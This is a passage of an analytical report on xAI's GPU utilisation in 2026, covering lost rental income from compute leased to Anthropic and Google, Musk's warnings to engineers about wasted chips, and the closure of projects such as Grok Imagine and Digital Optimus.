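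Most of the lost rent would have been profit, because xAI pays for the chips and buildings whether it trains on them or rents them out, and the electricity bill would be similar. But the calculation assumes someone would rent the extra GPUs at the same price. This seems reasonable for 2026, when Anthropic kept enlarging its order, but less so for later years. Older chips are also worth less. Anthropic's original payment of $1.25 billion a month works out to at most $5,400 for each of the 230,000 chips at Colossus 1, and at that price the amounts in the table would be about a third lower.

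The figures also depend on what the 11% measured. If it was an average that included idle chips, xAI could collect part of this money by renting those chips out, without making any run faster. If xAI had divided by the 8-bit peak and was really doing about as well as Beam, going from 11% to 40% wasn't realistic, so xAI could never have earned the largest of these sums.

From May, any GPU-hour that xAI wasted was one that Anthropic or Google might have paid for, whereas before then the waste involved only money xAI had already spent. This gave managers a much stronger reason to check how every chip was being used.

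### Musk's warnings about wasted GPUs

According to IT之家's summary of the Times report, Musk shared figures in a group chat with hundreds of the AI division's engineers to show them how far they were behind competitors. He began requiring some engineers to report on their work every week and justify their use of expensive GPUs. He also warned that anyone who wasted GPUs while the company was behind could lose their job, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

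Musk briefly renamed the SpaceX AI engineers' group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete". The Times, which saw the internal messages, dates this to August, the month in which xAI released Grok 4.6 and Musk told Cursor's staff that the company had fallen behind. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026), from 25 November, could give the impression that the change had just happened.

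The name may have been sarcasm meant to spur the engineers on rather than a description of the company's strategy. But Musk made a similar argument seriously. Faisal reports that Musk told employees that the money each chip earns matters more than a model's benchmark scores. He said companies that can't cover the cost of their chips could go bankrupt or end up renting out their computing power. Kitson (2026), in *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate*, calls it paradoxical that Musk's AI business earns enormous revenues by supporting the competitors it wants to beat.

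The warnings show that Musk still saw a problem with GPU use two months after Nicolls's deadline, but not that training runs were still slow. An engineer can waste a GPU by leaving it idle or by running a pointless experiment on it, even if the experiment runs efficiently. A weekly report to Musk would be more likely to reveal these problems than a badly scheduled exchange of gradients. The new rental income also raised the standard for GPU use, so managers might have objected in August to waste they had tolerated in 2025, even if the amount had fallen.

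Threats of dismissal can also make the measurements less reliable. An engineer who has to justify a block of GPUs every week has an incentive to rerun finished tests, although there is no good evidence that anyone at xAI did so.

xAI also cut back on projects that competed with its main models for chips and engineers. In September it closed a project for animated AI companions that Musk had promoted. In the fall it moved resources away from Digital Optimus, a joint project with Tesla to train Grok as an office worker, whose early tasks included playing the video games *Diablo* and *League of Legends*. Musk thought the team had made too little progress, and the Tesla engineers went to work on Grok's core models and coding.

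Grok Imagine, the image and video generator, followed in November. The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team* reports that the company laid off around 60 people, most of the team, within a week. IT之家 adds that Nicolls announced the decision in an internal memo, saying it would align the company's structure and resources with its top priorities. Video models need a lot of computing power, so the decision probably freed GPUs for Grok or for tenants, though neither report gives a number.

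These decisions mainly changed what xAI used its chips for. Closing a project can also raise the average MFU as a side effect, if its jobs were less efficient than the rest. At a staff meeting the same month, Nicolls said several times that xAI was behind Anthropic, as he had written in April that it was "clearly behind" the competition. The Times's account of the November meeting, as IT之家 relays it, doesn't mention training performance.
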